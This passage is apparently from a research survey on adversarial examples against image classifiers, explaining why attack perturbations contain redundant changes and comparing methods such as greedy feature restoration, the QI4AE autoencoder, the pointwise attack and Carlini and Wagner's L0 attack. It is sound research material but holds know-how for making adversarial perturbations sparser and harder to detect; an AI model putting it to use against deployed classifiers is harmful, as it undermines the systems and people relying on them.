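Restoring a feature to its original value lowers a penalised objective only when the norm term falls by more than the loss term rises. This always happens if the feature's change was working against the attack, because then both terms fall. It also happens with Carlini and Wagner's loss while the margin stays above κ, since the loss is constant there. The claim that restoring features lowers the objective makes little sense for FGSM, because its objective contains no norm. Restoring a feature whose change helped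 the attack makes the perturbation smaller but worsens that objective.

The claim could still be true for many of the L-BFGS examples in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, but we can't tell which ones from the reduction in norm alone. If the total fell for a given image, the attack had not found the best value of its objective, which would support their explanation for that image. If the total rose, the attack was trading distance for confidence, as its objective requires.

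### Sorting the causes

Redundant changes thus have several possible causes, and only one of them requires a non-linear network.

| Cause | How it arises | Needs a non-linear network? | Remedy other than restoring features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus margin | A loss that rewards confidence, a fixed budget, or an overshoot | No | Shrink the whole perturbation to the boundary |
| Norm mismatch | The attack minimises one norm and the researcher reports another | No | Attack in the norm that will be reported |
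| Non-convexity | The search ends in a local minimum, and a better point lies across a gap | Yes | Restart from other points |
| Unfinished optimisation | Too few steps, or a flat spot that stops progress | No | Run longer or change the optimiser |

Surplus margin is the easiest to quantify. Suppose the margin is additive, the clean margin is −a, the final margin is m, and all the features contribute equally. The attack raised the margin by a + m when an increase of a would have been enough, so about m/(a + m) of the features can be restored together. In the sign-step example this is 5/10, or half. When contributions are unequal, an attacker who restores the weakest features first can usually restore a larger share. To restore 90% of equally useful features, the final margin would have to be about nine times as large in magnitude as the clean margin. High restoration rates therefore suggest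 either a very large surplus or many features that contribute almost nothing.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured the excess length of DeepFool's perturbations on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They multiplied the perturbations by factors below 1 and checked how often the result still fooled the network. The success rate fell sharply near 0.9, whereas it would have collapsed just below 1 if the perturbations ended on the decision boundary. A typical perturbation was therefore about 10% longer than necessary, even without a change of direction. If every feature contributed equally to fooling the network, an attacker could restore about a tenth of them.

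A norm mismatch affects how much restoring a feature reduces the perturbation once an attack goes past the decision boundary. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) works through a linear classifier in which some weights are five times as large as others. The smallest L-infinity perturbation still changes every feature equally, while the smallest L2 perturbation is the solution to a separate problem. If the equal change ends on the boundary and every weight is nonzero, restoring any feature makes the attack fail, so the mismatch alone doesn't make a feature redundant. In the four-feature example, restoring the second and fourth features after the sign step halves L0, lowers L2 by 29% and leaves L-infinity unchanged.

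L2 attacks also have a mismatch with L0, but in the other direction. A small change to a previously unchanged feature adds to the margin in proportion to the size of the change, but adds to the squared distance in proportion to the square of that size. A small enough change is therefore always worth making if the gradient isn't zero, so an L2 attack ends up changing nearly every feature it can. In the smallest L2 perturbation above, the fourth feature accounts for 3% of the squared length but a quarter of the L0 count. Even a small surplus can make many such features removable, though removing them barely shortens the perturbation.

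### When the search stops too soon

An unfinished search makes a perturbation longer than necessary, but doesn't always leave redundant features. In the four-feature classifier, (1, 0, 0.5, 0) ends on the boundary with a length of 1.12. This is 22% longer than the best L2 perturbation, yet restoring either changed feature breaks the attack. The perturbation (1, 1, −1, 0) also ends on the boundary, but its change to the third feature works against the attack, so restoring that feature raises the margin to 2. In a linear classifier with no surplus margin, a feature can be restored only if its change works against the attack or has no effect. Changes that work against the attack can arise because the gradient changes along the way, so a step that helped early on may do harm later.

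A true L2 minimum contains no removable changes, at least where the boundary is smooth and the limits on pixel values play no part. The perturbation there is perpendicular to the boundary, so each feature's change is proportional to its gradient and increases the margin. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues checked this for DeepFool by scaling each perturbation back to the boundary and measuring its angle. Many were clearly misaligned. They then built an attack that alternates DeepFool's steps with a projection that corrects the perturbation's direction. On CIFAR-10, with network designs from earlier attack papers, this reduced the median L2 norm from 0.15 to 0.10 but raised gradient calculations from 14 to 32. Trimming DeepFool's perturbations by 10%, a figure from a separate experiment, would only have reduced the norm to about 0.135, so most of the improvement probably came from the better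 direction.

The paper that proved the L-infinity result also tested whether FAB, Croce and Hein's boundary attack, reaches such a minimum in practice. A point passed if its margin was within 0.1 of zero, nearly all of its largest changes pushed the right way, and more than 80% of the features changed by less than the maximum had a gradient smaller than 0.1. With 100 iterations, FAB found points that met all three criteria for about 85% of the correctly classified images. With 20 iterations, the points still met the first two but barely met the third. An attack can therefore reach the boundary long before the individual features have settled. The L2 check only requires roughly the right direction, and FAB passed it for over 90% of images.

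Features can also get stuck at flat spots in the loss. Carlini and Wagner tried a version of their attack in which the optimiser could push a feature beyond its valid range, while the network received a clipped value. Once a feature is well past the limit, small changes to it no longer affect the clipped image, so its gradient is zero. The feature then stays at the end of its range even if a smaller change would be better, and running the attack for longer wouldn't fix this. With their preferred loss and random targets on MNIST, this version gave an average L2 distortion of 4.11, against 3.47 for the tanh substitution they adopted. More steps do help the tanh version, but only up to a point. In 92% of cases, the optimiser had come within about 5% of its best result after 1,000 iterations.

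### Changes the network does not respond to

Some changes to an image can be large without changing any of the network's scores. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) call these harmless perturbations in *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix A. If the layer has more inputs than outputs, there are nonzero directions v for which Av = 0, and adding any multiple of v to the input leaves the output unchanged. For a layer with n inputs and m independent outputs, these directions span n − m dimensions. If this is the network's first layer, the same directions are harmless for every image.

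Any perturbation splits into a harmless part and a part at right angles to it. Chen and colleagues prove that the second part is the shortest perturbation in L2 that has the same effect on the layer's output. For the sign step (1, 1, 1, 1) in the four-feature classifier, the harmless part is (−0.33, 0, 0.33, 0.67). Its contributions to the margin are −1.33, 0, 0.67 and 0.67, which add up to zero. The remaining part, (1.33, 1, 0.67, 0.33), gives the same margin of +5 as the full step, but its length is 1.83 instead of 2.

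Removing the harmless part is different from restoring features. In this example it restores none of the four and increases the first change from 1 to 1.33, which raises the L-infinity norm. A harmless direction usually combines many features whose effects cancel, and restoring only one of them stops the effects from cancelling. A harmless direction coincides with a single feature only when that feature has no effect on the network's output, in which case the feature can always be restored.

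The margin depends on the image only through Ax, so by the chain rule its gradient has the form Aᵀg for some vector g. This gradient is at a right angle to every harmless direction, so a plain gradient step adds no change in those directions. Taking the sign of each entry changes the entries' proportions, which generally tilts the step into harmless directions, as happened when (4, 3, 2, 1) became (1, 1, 1, 1). Clipping can do the same, and a random starting point will usually have a harmless part. An L2 penalty gradually removes the harmless part, because it adds distance without lowering the loss, but a fixed-budget attack has no such penalty.

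It is less clear how much this matters for ordinary image classifiers, because many of their first layers have more outputs than inputs. On CIFAR-10, a first convolutional layer that halves the image's width and height has exactly harmless directions only if it has fewer than 12 filters. Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 model has 64 filters and doesn't halve the image, so its first layer has more than 50,000 outputs for 3,072 inputs. When a layer has no exactly harmless direction, Chen and colleagues look for the least harmful one, which can be nearly harmless. At 32 times the smallest size they tested, perturbations in such directions moved a ResNet-50's outputs by an average of about 0.01 on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.0 for random noise.

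Later layers can make more perturbations harmless, and which ones depends on the image. A negative input to a ReLU can fall further or rise as far as zero without changing the output. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in a small patch, so the other values can change without affecting the output as long as they stay below the largest. An attacker can use this freedom only if some change to the image produces the required values inside the network.

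*One Bit Matters* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2018) uses "redundancy" to mean information in the input that the classifier doesn't need for its task, which is different from a harmless direction. Its toy network has to decide whether two binary inputs are equal, and it also receives a third, irrelevant input. Of the nine combinations of weights tried for the third input, only setting both weights to zero prevented errors. With the others, the network gave the wrong answer for four or six of the eight possible inputs. An attacker can therefore benefit from changing a redundant input if the network responds to it, and restoring that input could undo the attack.

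## How much did the first dedicated study remove, and how?

On two small networks, Nguyen and colleagues restored an average of between 82% and 95% of the changed features after the attack had finished, without losing the adversarial label. This reduced the perturbations' L2 norm by 57% to 81%. They knew of no earlier work that treated this as a separate step. They compared a greedy search, which restores features in blocks, with a two-stage method, in which a trained autoencoder picks out features that look redundant before the greedy search refines the result. The first author later named the two-stage method QI4AE (Quality Improvement for Adversarial Examples) in his doctoral thesis, *Các phương pháp đảm bảo tính chắc chắn cho một số mô* (Nguyễn, 2023), which also contains a closely related experiment on more attacks.

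### Restoring features in shrinking blocks

The greedy search needs the adversarial example, the original image, the network's labels and a starting block size. It works as follows:

1. List the changed features from the top left corner of the image to the bottom right.
2. Cut the list into blocks of the current size.
3. Restore every feature in a block at once and run the network. If the label changes, undo the block. Otherwise keep it restored, and go on to the next block.
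4. After the last block, halve the block size, rounding down, and start again with the features that are still changed.

The block sizes were 6, 3 and 1 for MNIST, and 60, 30, 15, 7, 3 and 1 for CIFAR-10. Large blocks save time when most changes are redundant, because the search can restore 60 features with one run of the network. If an attack changed every feature, the search needs at most 131 + 262 + 784 = 1,177 runs for a 784-feature MNIST digit and 4,895 for a CIFAR-10 picture. In practice it needs fewer, since every block it restores shortens the list for the next pass.

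The paper is inconsistent about the last pass. Its pseudocode goes down to blocks of one feature, but in the text's description, the search runs only while the block size is greater than 1, which would skip that pass. Without it, the result could still contain features that are redundant on their own. The version in Nguyễn's thesis includes blocks of one, though it can stop early once the share of restored features levels off.

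### How the order changes the result

The four-feature linear classifier from the previous section has weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a clean margin of −5. A sign step changes every feature by 1 and raises the margin to 5. The table shows two runs of the greedy search with blocks of one feature, one in reading order and one starting from the smallest weight.

| Test | Reading order | Smallest weight first |
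|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feature 1: margin 1, keep restored | Feature 4: margin 4, keep restored |
| 2 | Feature 2: margin −2, undo | Feature 3: margin 2, keep restored |
| 3 | Feature 3: margin −1, undo | Feature 2: margin −1, undo |
| 4 | Feature 4: margin 0, undo | Feature 1: margin −2, undo |
| Still changed | 2, 3 and 4 | 1 and 2 |

Both results are irreducible, but restoring features in reading order leaves three changed features and an L2 norm of 1.73, while starting from the smallest weight leaves two and a norm of 1.41. Reading order does worse because it restores the most useful feature first, which uses up four-fifths of the surplus margin.

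The block size also affects the result. With blocks of two in reading order, the search can't restore features 1 and 2 together, because the margin would fall to −2. It can restore 3 and 4, which leaves a margin of 2, and the single-feature pass then changes nothing. Larger blocks give the better result here because pairing feature 1 with feature 2 prevents the search from restoring feature 1 first. If the same weights were arranged differently, larger blocks could do worse.

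In a real image, the surplus goes to whichever features come first in the list, so a useful change near the top is more likely to be removed than an equally useful one near the bottom.

### Why one pass over single features may not be enough

Every feature still changed at the end of the single-feature pass has failed a test, but the search tested most of them before restoring others further down the list. A feature that failed earlier can pass now only if those later restorations raised the margin the image has without that feature's change. In a linear classifier where every change helps the attack, restoring features can only lower the margin, so one pass is enough.

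A single pass can leave redundant changes behind when some change works against the attack. Suppose the clean margin is −1 and the changes to features A, B and C add 0.8, −2.5 and 3, for a total margin of 0.3. The search first tries restoring A, but that would lower the margin to −0.5 and make the attack fail, so A stays changed. Restoring B raises the margin to 2.8. Restoring C would then lower it to −0.2, so C stays changed too. The search ends with A and C changed, although A is now redundant because C alone gives a margin of 2.

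In a non-linear network, B's effect depends on the other features, so B may have helped the full attack and begun to hurt it only after the search restored some of them. The fix is to repeat the single-feature pass until a complete pass restores nothing. Neither the paper's algorithm nor the thesis's version does this, so neither guarantees an irreducible perturbation.

### Training a network to spot redundant features

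The greedy search starts from scratch on every image. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to learn from earlier searches, so they trained an autoencoder to predict which features are redundant. Like an ordinary autoencoder, it shrinks the image and then enlarges it, using convolutional layers, but instead of reproducing its input, it estimates the probability that each feature is redundant.

The training labels come from the single-feature test, with 1 for a changed feature that passes and 0 for one that fails. Training minimises binary cross-entropy, averaged over the features. If the autoencoder outputs p for a feature, the loss is −ln p when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when it is 0.

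The method cleans a new adversarial example by restoring all features whose output exceeds a threshold in a single step. If this removes the adversarial label, the threshold should go up so that fewer features qualify. If the label remains, the method uses the greedy search to find more features to restore.

The labels are the weak point because each one describes the effect of restoring a single feature, while the autoencoder's output is used to choose which features to restore together. After the sign step in the four-feature example, every feature is redundant on its own, so the correct training labels are 1, 1, 1, 1. An autoencoder that predicted them perfectly would restore every feature and return the original image, with a margin of −5. Features 1 and 4 also get the same label, although feature 1 contributes 4 to the margin and feature 4 contributes 1.

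The threshold partly makes up for this. Cross-entropy is lowest when p equals the fraction of similar training examples in which the feature was redundant. A threshold of 0.99 therefore selects features that almost never mattered in similar images, and these probably have small effects. This gives the method a rough ranking, but it doesn't check how the effects add up.

Averaged over thresholds of 0.93, 0.96 and 0.99, joint restoration of the autoencoder's selection kept the adversarial label for 81% to 92% of test examples, depending on the dataset and the attack. For the other 8% to 19%, it restored too much. Nguyen and colleagues plot only one case in detail, FGSM on MNIST. The share of examples that kept the label there approached 100% as the threshold neared 1, while the reduction in norm peaked at a threshold somewhat above 0.9 and then fell slightly.

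The greedy clean-up only restores more features to their original values and never puts a change back. If the autoencoder removes a useful change but the label stays intact, the clean-up can't correct that mistake and has less surplus margin to work with.

### What the two methods removed

Nguyen and colleagues attacked LeNet-5 on MNIST, making it classify 9s as 4s, and AlexNet on CIFAR-10, making it classify trucks as horses. LeNet-5 had a test accuracy of 98.82% and AlexNet 76.22%. For each network, they generated adversarial examples with FGSM, box-constrained L-BFGS and an adversarial transformation network (ATN). They trained a separate autoencoder for each of the six combinations of network and attack on about 6,000 examples and tested it on about 1,000 others. The table gives the average reduction rates and the time needed for the whole test set.

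| Dataset and attack | L0, greedy alone | L0, with autoencoder | L2, greedy alone | L2, with autoencoder | Seconds, greedy alone | Seconds, with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 82.40% | 82.58% | 68.07% | 68.91% | 80.3 | 14.2 |
| MNIST, L-BFGS | 82.30% | 82.38% | 72.79% | 68.01% | 98.3 | 28.8 |
| MNIST, ATN | 94.27% | 95.20% | 56.77% | 59.67% | 120.2 | 21.5 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 84.92% | 85.27% | 79.31% | 81.07% | 250.8 | 32.8 |
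| CIFAR-10, L-BFGS | 87.14% | 83.90% | 66.54% | 63.8% | 261.1 | 49.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ATN | 88.69% | 86.45% | 66.09% | 68.27% | 254.5 | 65.5 |

The greedy search removes about the same amount with or without the autoencoder. Averaged over the six rows, both versions reduce L2 by 68.3%, and L0 falls by 86.6% without the autoencoder and 86.0% with it. The autoencoder version does better in 8 of the 12 comparisons, but mostly by small margins, and the margins are somewhat larger where it does worse. In L2, it does worse only after L-BFGS, where its reduction is 3 to 5 percentage points smaller.

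The abstract gives the proposed method's L2 reduction as 56% to 81%, but the method's lowest reduction in the results is 59.67%. The 56% appears to come from the greedy baseline, whose reduction on the same examples was 56.77%. The English summary of the doctoral thesis, VNU University of Engineering and Technology's *Information on Doctoral Thesis*, repeats the 56%, although the thesis's results chapter gives 59.67% to 81.07%.

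The reductions may vary widely between images. FGSM changes nearly every feature by the same amount, so restoring a share r of them should lower L2 by 1 − √(1 − r). Restoring 85% of features on CIFAR-10 should therefore lower L2 by about 61%, but the reported reduction is around 80%. Clipping at the ends of the pixel range could explain part of the gap, as could a split between images that kept very few changes and images that kept most of them. For example, if four-fifths of the images kept a single changed feature and the rest kept three-quarters of theirs, the average reductions would be 85% in L0 and 81% in L2. The study doesn't report how much the reductions varied, so this is only one pattern that would fit, but Nguyễn reports that his greedy search sometimes cut hundreds of changed pixels down to one.

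### What the autoencoder saves

The clear gain from the autoencoder is speed. On Google Colab, the greedy search alone took 80 to 261 seconds for about 1,000 examples, while the two-stage method took 14 to 66 seconds, which is 3.4 to 7.6 times faster. The autoencoder accounts for only 1 to 4 of those seconds. It restores most of the redundant features in one step, so the greedy search has far fewer to check. The paper's introduction gives the time as "several seconds" per 1,000 examples, which is true only of the autoencoder stage.

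These times also leave out the preparation. Producing the training labels takes one run of the attacked network for every changed feature in 6,000 examples, or up to 4.7 million runs for MNIST and 18.4 million for CIFAR-10. For MNIST, that is at least four times as many runs as the greedy search needs to clean all 1,000 test examples. At the greedy search's speed, producing the labels for FGSM would take more than five minutes. The autoencoder saves about 66 seconds per 1,000 examples, so it would have to clean roughly 5,000 to make up that time, not counting the 300 passes through the data needed to train it. The labelling runs don't depend on one another, so large batches could make them quicker. Even so, the method saves time overall only for someone who wants to clean many examples of the same attack on the same network.

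### Ranking pixels before restoring them

PatternAttack, from the same group, puts the changed pixels in order of estimated influence before restoring them, weakest first. It also generates its own adversarial examples, with an ATN that can change all pixels, only those at the edge of an object, or only those that most influence the class score. As Nguyễn describes it in the thesis, the search again works in shrinking blocks, and it recalculates the ranking each time the block size changes. (The thesis also narrows the definition of redundancy: adding the redundant change alone to the original image must leave the label correct. The algorithm never checks this.)

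One of the ranking formulas, COI, multiplies a pixel's current value by the gradient of the target label's probability. Two others come from the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), an earlier method that chooses which pixels to change. They give a pixel a high score if changing its value in one direction would raise the target label's probability and lower the other labels' probabilities.

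To a first approximation, restoring a pixel lowers the margin by the pixel's change multiplied by the margin's gradient. None of these formulas quite measures this effect. COI uses the pixel's value instead of its change. The two are equal if the pixel was black in the original image, as most pixels in an MNIST image are. But if the attack turned a white pixel black, its value and COI score are both 0, so the search restores it among the first even if the attack depends on it. The JSMA formulas ignore the size of the change.

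Nguyễn compared the rankings with a random order and found that they made the search faster on MNIST, while JSMA levelled off soonest on CIFAR-10. These findings are about speed and don't show that a good order removes more in the end, as it did in the four-feature example. The thesis also reprints the 2022 study's greedy results unchanged but attributes them to the ranked algorithm, whereas the 2022 paper describes reading order, so it is unclear which order produced the greedy columns in the table above.

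The PatternAttack experiments used LeNet-5 and AlexNet on both datasets. They also included Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which was not in the 2022 study. The next table gives the average reductions in L0 and L2.

| Network and labels | FGSM | L-BFGS | ATN, all pixels | Carlini and Wagner L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 9 to 7 | 91.5% / 69.2% | 93.4% / 75.6% | 98.0% / 69.6% | 7.9% / 0.1% |
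| LeNet-5, 9 to 4 | 85.7% / 68.5% | 88.6% / 56.8% | 96.7% / 65.2% | 6.5% / 0.1% |
| AlexNet, truck to horse | 87.8% / 82.7% | 95.7% / 79.0% | 89.7% / 67.6% | 0.8% / 4.5% |
| LeNet-5, truck to deer | 98.0% / 89.0% | 94.0% / 82.9% | 89.4% / 65.9% | 3.3% / 1.3% |

The figures for FGSM and the unrestricted ATN resemble those of the 2022 study wherever the network and labels match, but the L-BFGS figures don't. With L-BFGS, the greedy search lowered L2 on LeNet-5 by 57% here and 73% in the 2022 study, and on AlexNet by 79% here and 67% there. These gaps are far larger than any between the greedy search and the two-stage method. How the experimenters ran the attack, or which images they kept, seems to affect the reduction more than how they removed the noise.

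Restricting the attack in advance did not prevent redundancy. On MNIST, the search still removed 72% to 84% of the changes made by the ATN that could alter only the 100 most influential pixels. If the ATN had changed all 100, roughly 16 to 28 changed pixels would remain.

### What the L-BFGS result implies

In the 2022 study, the L-BFGS perturbations on MNIST shrank by 68% to 73%, so they started out 3.1 to 3.7 times as long as they ended. That is a large excess for an attack whose objective includes L2 distance. A linear classifier shows how much of that excess a fully converged attack could account for.

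At the minimum of squared distance plus loss, each change is proportional to its feature's weight. The feature's contribution to the margin and its squared change are then both proportional to the square of the weight, so a feature that supplies 10% of the rise in the margin also supplies 10% of the squared length. If the attack raised the margin from −a to m, the search can give up less than m/(a + m) of that rise. Whichever features it restores, L2 therefore falls by less than

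1 − √(a/(a + m)).

For a 68% reduction, the final margin must be at least 8.8 times the clean margin, and for a 73% reduction, at least 12.5 times.

Margins that large are hard to reach with a working distance penalty because cross-entropy is almost flat there. In the four-feature example, weighting the loss by 0.99 and squared distance by 0.01 gives a final margin of about 5. The clean margin is −5, so restoring features could then lower L2 by at most 29%. A 68% reduction would require a margin of 44, and reaching it would require a loss weight more than 10¹⁹ times the distance weight.

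Real networks may not need such a large final margin. If the clean margin was only −0.5, a final margin of 4.4 would be enough, and in a non-linear network the contributions need not match the squared changes. Nguyen and colleagues don't report the margins or the values of c, which weights the loss in their version. But unless the clean margins were small, most likely either the optimiser stopped well short of the minimum or c was so large that distance had almost no influence.

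The thesis makes the second explanation more plausible, at least for the PatternAttack experiments. Nguyễn ran L-BFGS with six fixed weights on the loss (0.01, 0.05, 0.5, 0.95, 0.99 and 1), whereas the original attack chose the weight separately for each image. At a weight of 1, the distance term vanishes, so nothing in the objective keeps the adversarial example close to the original image. The average success rate was only 22% to 38%, so most of the successes probably came from the larger weights, where the penalty on distance was weakest.

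This weight strongly affects the size of the perturbation. In an earlier paper from the group, *An Autoencoder-based Method for Targeted Attack on Deep Neural Network Models*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues trained an autoencoder to turn MNIST digits into 7s. When they raised the weight on the loss from 0.0005 to 0.005, successes among 1,000 images rose from 12 to 661, and the average L2 norm of the successful perturbations rose from 3.2 to 6.3.

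The same greedy search removed at most 4.5% of the L2 norm from perturbations made by Carlini and Wagner's attack, which also tunes the weight to each image and has a floor in its loss. On MNIST it restored 7% to 8% of the changed features but lowered the L2 norm by only 0.1%, so those features had hardly changed. On the same networks and labels, L-BFGS perturbations lost 57% to 83% of their L2 norm. If local minima of the networks' non-linear scores were the main cause of redundancy, they should have affected Carlini and Wagner's attack too. The difference suggests that the loss and the choice of weight matter more.

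### How far the figures carry

The 2022 study covers only one pair of labels per dataset, out of the 90 ordered pairs that ten classes allow. Because a 9 and a 4 look alike, the margin that an attack has to overcome may be unusually small for that pair, which would make a larger share of the perturbation redundant. Each autoencoder was trained on one attack, one network and one pair of labels, and the study includes no tests on a different attack, network or pair. Cleaning examples for all 90 pairs might require 90 autoencoders per attack.

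Of the three attacks, only L-BFGS tries to minimise distance for each image, and its result depends heavily on c. FGSM has no distance term, and the ATN reduces distance only on average. Neither the study nor the PatternAttack experiments include DeepFool.

Both sets of experiments used images of at most 32 × 32 pixels. The summary from VNU University of Engineering and Technology lists this as a limitation of PatternAttack, which nobody had yet tested on images as large as ImageNet's. It also lists the difficulty of choosing the ATN's architecture and objective weights. It gives limitations for three of the thesis's four methods, but none for QI4AE.

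## Which other methods undo unneeded changes, and what do they guarantee?

Several earlier methods resemble that of Nguyen and colleagues, who wrote that they knew of no similar work. Three attacks published between 2018 and 2020 end by removing changes from a successful adversarial example, and one of those papers treats "redundant noises" as a problem in much the same sense. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, from 2016, also discards unneeded pixels. These papers built removal into their own attacks, whereas Nguyen and colleagues applied it to other people's attacks and trained an autoencoder to speed it up.

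All these methods check the label as they go, so they return an image that the classifier still misclassifies. Only the pointwise attack also guarantees an irreducible perturbation.

### Restoring pixels until none can go

The pointwise attack comes from Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. It is decision-based, meaning it uses only the classifier's predicted label, without scores or gradients. It first adds salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, until the network misclassifies the image. It then goes through the changed pixels, restoring each one if the image stays misclassified, and repeats this until it can't restore any more.

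On an ordinary MNIST network, the pointwise attack needed a median of 9 changed pixels. Schott and colleagues also ran salt-and-pepper noise without the removal step as a baseline, and it needed 44. The removal step can determine whether a network looks robust. With at most 12 pixels changed, a network trained to resist L-infinity attacks kept 56% accuracy against the noise alone, but 0% against the pointwise attack.

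*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (2019) compares the pointwise attack's 9 pixels on MNIST with the 8.5 that Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack needed, and calls the two attacks comparably effective. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a median, the second is a mean, and the networks differed. The pointwise attack does much worse in L2, because each pixel it leaves changed is still fully black or white. Its median L2 distance on the ordinary network was 3.4, against 1.1 for the best of all the attacks tried.

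Schott and colleagues also describe a removal step that needs no queries. Some of their networks first round every pixel to 0 or 1, using a threshold of 0.5. If an attack moves a pixel from 0.2 to 0.4, the network receives 0 either way, so the attacker can restore it to 0.2. If the attack moves it from 0.2 to 0.9, the attacker can pull it back to 0.5. Both changes are safe for any number of pixels at once, because the rounded image stays the same.

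### What delta debugging guarantees

The pointwise attack's stopping rule guarantees that no single change can be removed, a property called 1-minimality in delta debugging. The best-known delta debugging algorithm, which Zeller and Hildebrandt published in 2002, gives the same guarantee but searches differently. It splits the changes that make a program fail into two parts and tests each part alone. If one part still causes the failure, the algorithm discards the rest and starts again on that part. Otherwise it splits the changes into smaller parts, and tests each part alone and then all the changes except that part. It stops when the parts are single changes and leaving out any one of them makes the failure disappear.

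Keeping only half of the changes in an adversarial example works when the surplus is large. If all the changed features contribute equally and their effects add up, half of them are enough whenever the final margin exceeds the size of the clean margin. The algorithm could then halve the perturbation with one or two runs of the network, and repeat this until the surplus runs out.

The guarantee can take few extra runs. If an attack changed all 784 features of an MNIST digit and a first pass of single-feature tests restored all but 9, confirming that none of the 9 can be restored takes 9 more runs. In the worst case, every pass restores just one feature, and the total reaches 784 + 783 + … + 1 = 307,720 runs. After an FGSM attack on MNIST, a final check would add about 140 runs to Nguyen and colleagues' greedy search, which can already take more than 1,000.

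Methods for generating counterfactual explanations can also undo unneeded changes. These explanations tell a person what would have changed a model's decision, for example that a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant had a higher income and one fewer credit card. A method may first find a set of changes that reverses the decision, then restore the original values one at a time as long as the decision stays reversed. This shortens the explanation, and if the method repeats the pass until it can restore nothing more, every remaining change is necessary given the others.

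### Why the smallest set is harder to find

If the features' effects simply add up, the attacker can easily find the smallest set of changes that still works by restoring features from weakest to strongest and stopping when the next restoration would undo the attack. No smaller selection from the same changes can work, because the remaining ones are the strongest.

Interactions between features can make this ordering useless. Suppose an attack changes four features, A, B, C and D, from 0 to 1, and the margin is

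m = min(A + B, A + C, A + D) − 0.5.

Suppose an attack changes four features, A, B, C and D, and succeeds if either A alone or B, C and D together stay changed. A ReLU network can compute this rule exactly. The margin is 1.5 with all four changed, and restoring any one of them lowers it to 0.5, so testing each feature separately can't distinguish A from the others. Yet if the attacker restores A first, B, C and D must all stay changed, whereas restoring B, C and D first leaves only A changed, which is enough for the attack to succeed.

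The attack in this example must change at least one feature in each of the groups {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, D}. With many features and overlapping groups, finding the smallest set of features that does this is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard.

### Attacking again with fewer pixels

Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack removes pixels by attacking the image repeatedly. It starts with every pixel free to change and works as follows:

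1. Run the L2 attack, changing only the pixels that are still free.
2. Score each free pixel by multiplying its change by the gradient of the loss at the adversarial image. The product estimates how much the change contributed. (The printed formula needs a minus sign, since a helpful change lowers the loss.)
3. Freeze the pixel with the lowest contribution at its original value.
4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, and keep the last success.

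The earlier four-feature classifier, with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a clean margin of −5, shows why the repeated attack matters. In this example, no feature can change by more than 1, and a margin of zero counts as success.

| Run | Free features | Smallest L2 perturbation | L2 norm | Feature frozen next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | (0.67, 0.50, 0.33, 0.17) | 0.91 | 4 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | (0.69, 0.52, 0.34, 0) | 0.93 | 3 |
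| 3 | 1, 2 | (0.80, 0.60, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | none, as the margin only reaches −1 | – | – |

The perturbation from the first run is irreducible, so restoring features would remove none of its four changes. Re-optimising removes two of them, because the remaining features can change more to compensate. Removing the weakest features after a sign step also leaves features 1 and 2, but changes each by 1, giving an L2 norm of 1.41.

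Carlini and Wagner call the final set of pixels "minimal (but possibly not minimum)", but their procedure doesn't guarantee that the set is minimal. The attack stops at the first failure, so it has tried removing only one pixel from the final set, the one with the lowest score. Another pixel might still be removable. The lowest-scoring pixel might be removable too, because the L2 attack can miss an adversarial example that exists.

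The score still seems to be a good way to choose which pixels to freeze. When Carlini and Wagner ignored the gradient and froze the pixel with the smallest change, the attack ended with 1.5 times as many changed pixels. With the full score and random target labels, it changed an average of 16 pixels on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10. JSMA, which starts with no changed pixels and adds them, changed 45 and 58 in the better of its two versions. On ImageNet, where JSMA was too slow to run, the attack changed an average of 410 pixels for a random target and 5,200 for the least likely label.

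Freezing one pixel at a time to get from 784 to 16 takes 768 successful reruns of an attack that needs many steps. To save time, each rerun starts from the previous solution, which is usually close to the new one. This made the L0 attack about as fast as the L2 attack from a single starting point on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it was still much slower on ImageNet.

*GreedyFool* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) replaces the full rerun with an adjustment that takes less computation. It first adds pixels with large gradients until the network misclassifies the image. It then restores the pixel with the smallest change to its original value and tries the remaining perturbation at a series of sizes, from 1 up to the per-pixel limit, on a scale of 0 to 255. If the network still misclassifies the image at any of these sizes, the attack keeps the smallest one that works. If not, it puts the pixel's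 change back and marks the pixel as necessary.

In the four-feature example, rescaling would give the same results as the full reruns, because the remaining changes are already in the right proportions. A real network's gradients shift as the image changes, so the two methods can give different results. Like Nguyen and colleagues' greedy search, GreedyFool never retests a pixel that it has marked as necessary.

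On Inception v3, an ImageNet network, with each pixel value allowed to change by at most 10, GreedyFool's removal step lowered the mean number of changed pixels from 537 to 427 (about 20%) and the median from 188 to 161 (14%). Nguyen and colleagues reported much larger reductions, of 82% to 95%, on small networks. GreedyFool's first stage selects only pixels with large gradients and stops as soon as the label changes, so it leaves little surplus margin.

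Dong and colleagues rank pixels only by how much each was changed, the rule that did worse in Carlini and Wagner's test. It may do less harm in GreedyFool because the method's steps are proportional to the gradient, so the smallest changes tend to fall on the pixels with the least effect.

Re-optimisation can lower one norm by raising another. When GreedyFool could change each pixel by its full range, it needed a median of 27 changed pixels and the L2 norm was 2.66. When each change was limited to 2.5, it needed 1,121 pixels, but the L2 norm fell to 0.28. Large changes to a few pixels can also make an attack detectable. Zuo, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L_0 Adversarial Examples*, trained a detector for isolated, extreme pixels on CIFAR-10. It detected 97.1% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack and 99.7% of those from JSMA. Restoring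 features, by contrast, never enlarges the remaining changes, so it can't raise any of the four norms.

### Removing changes with few queries

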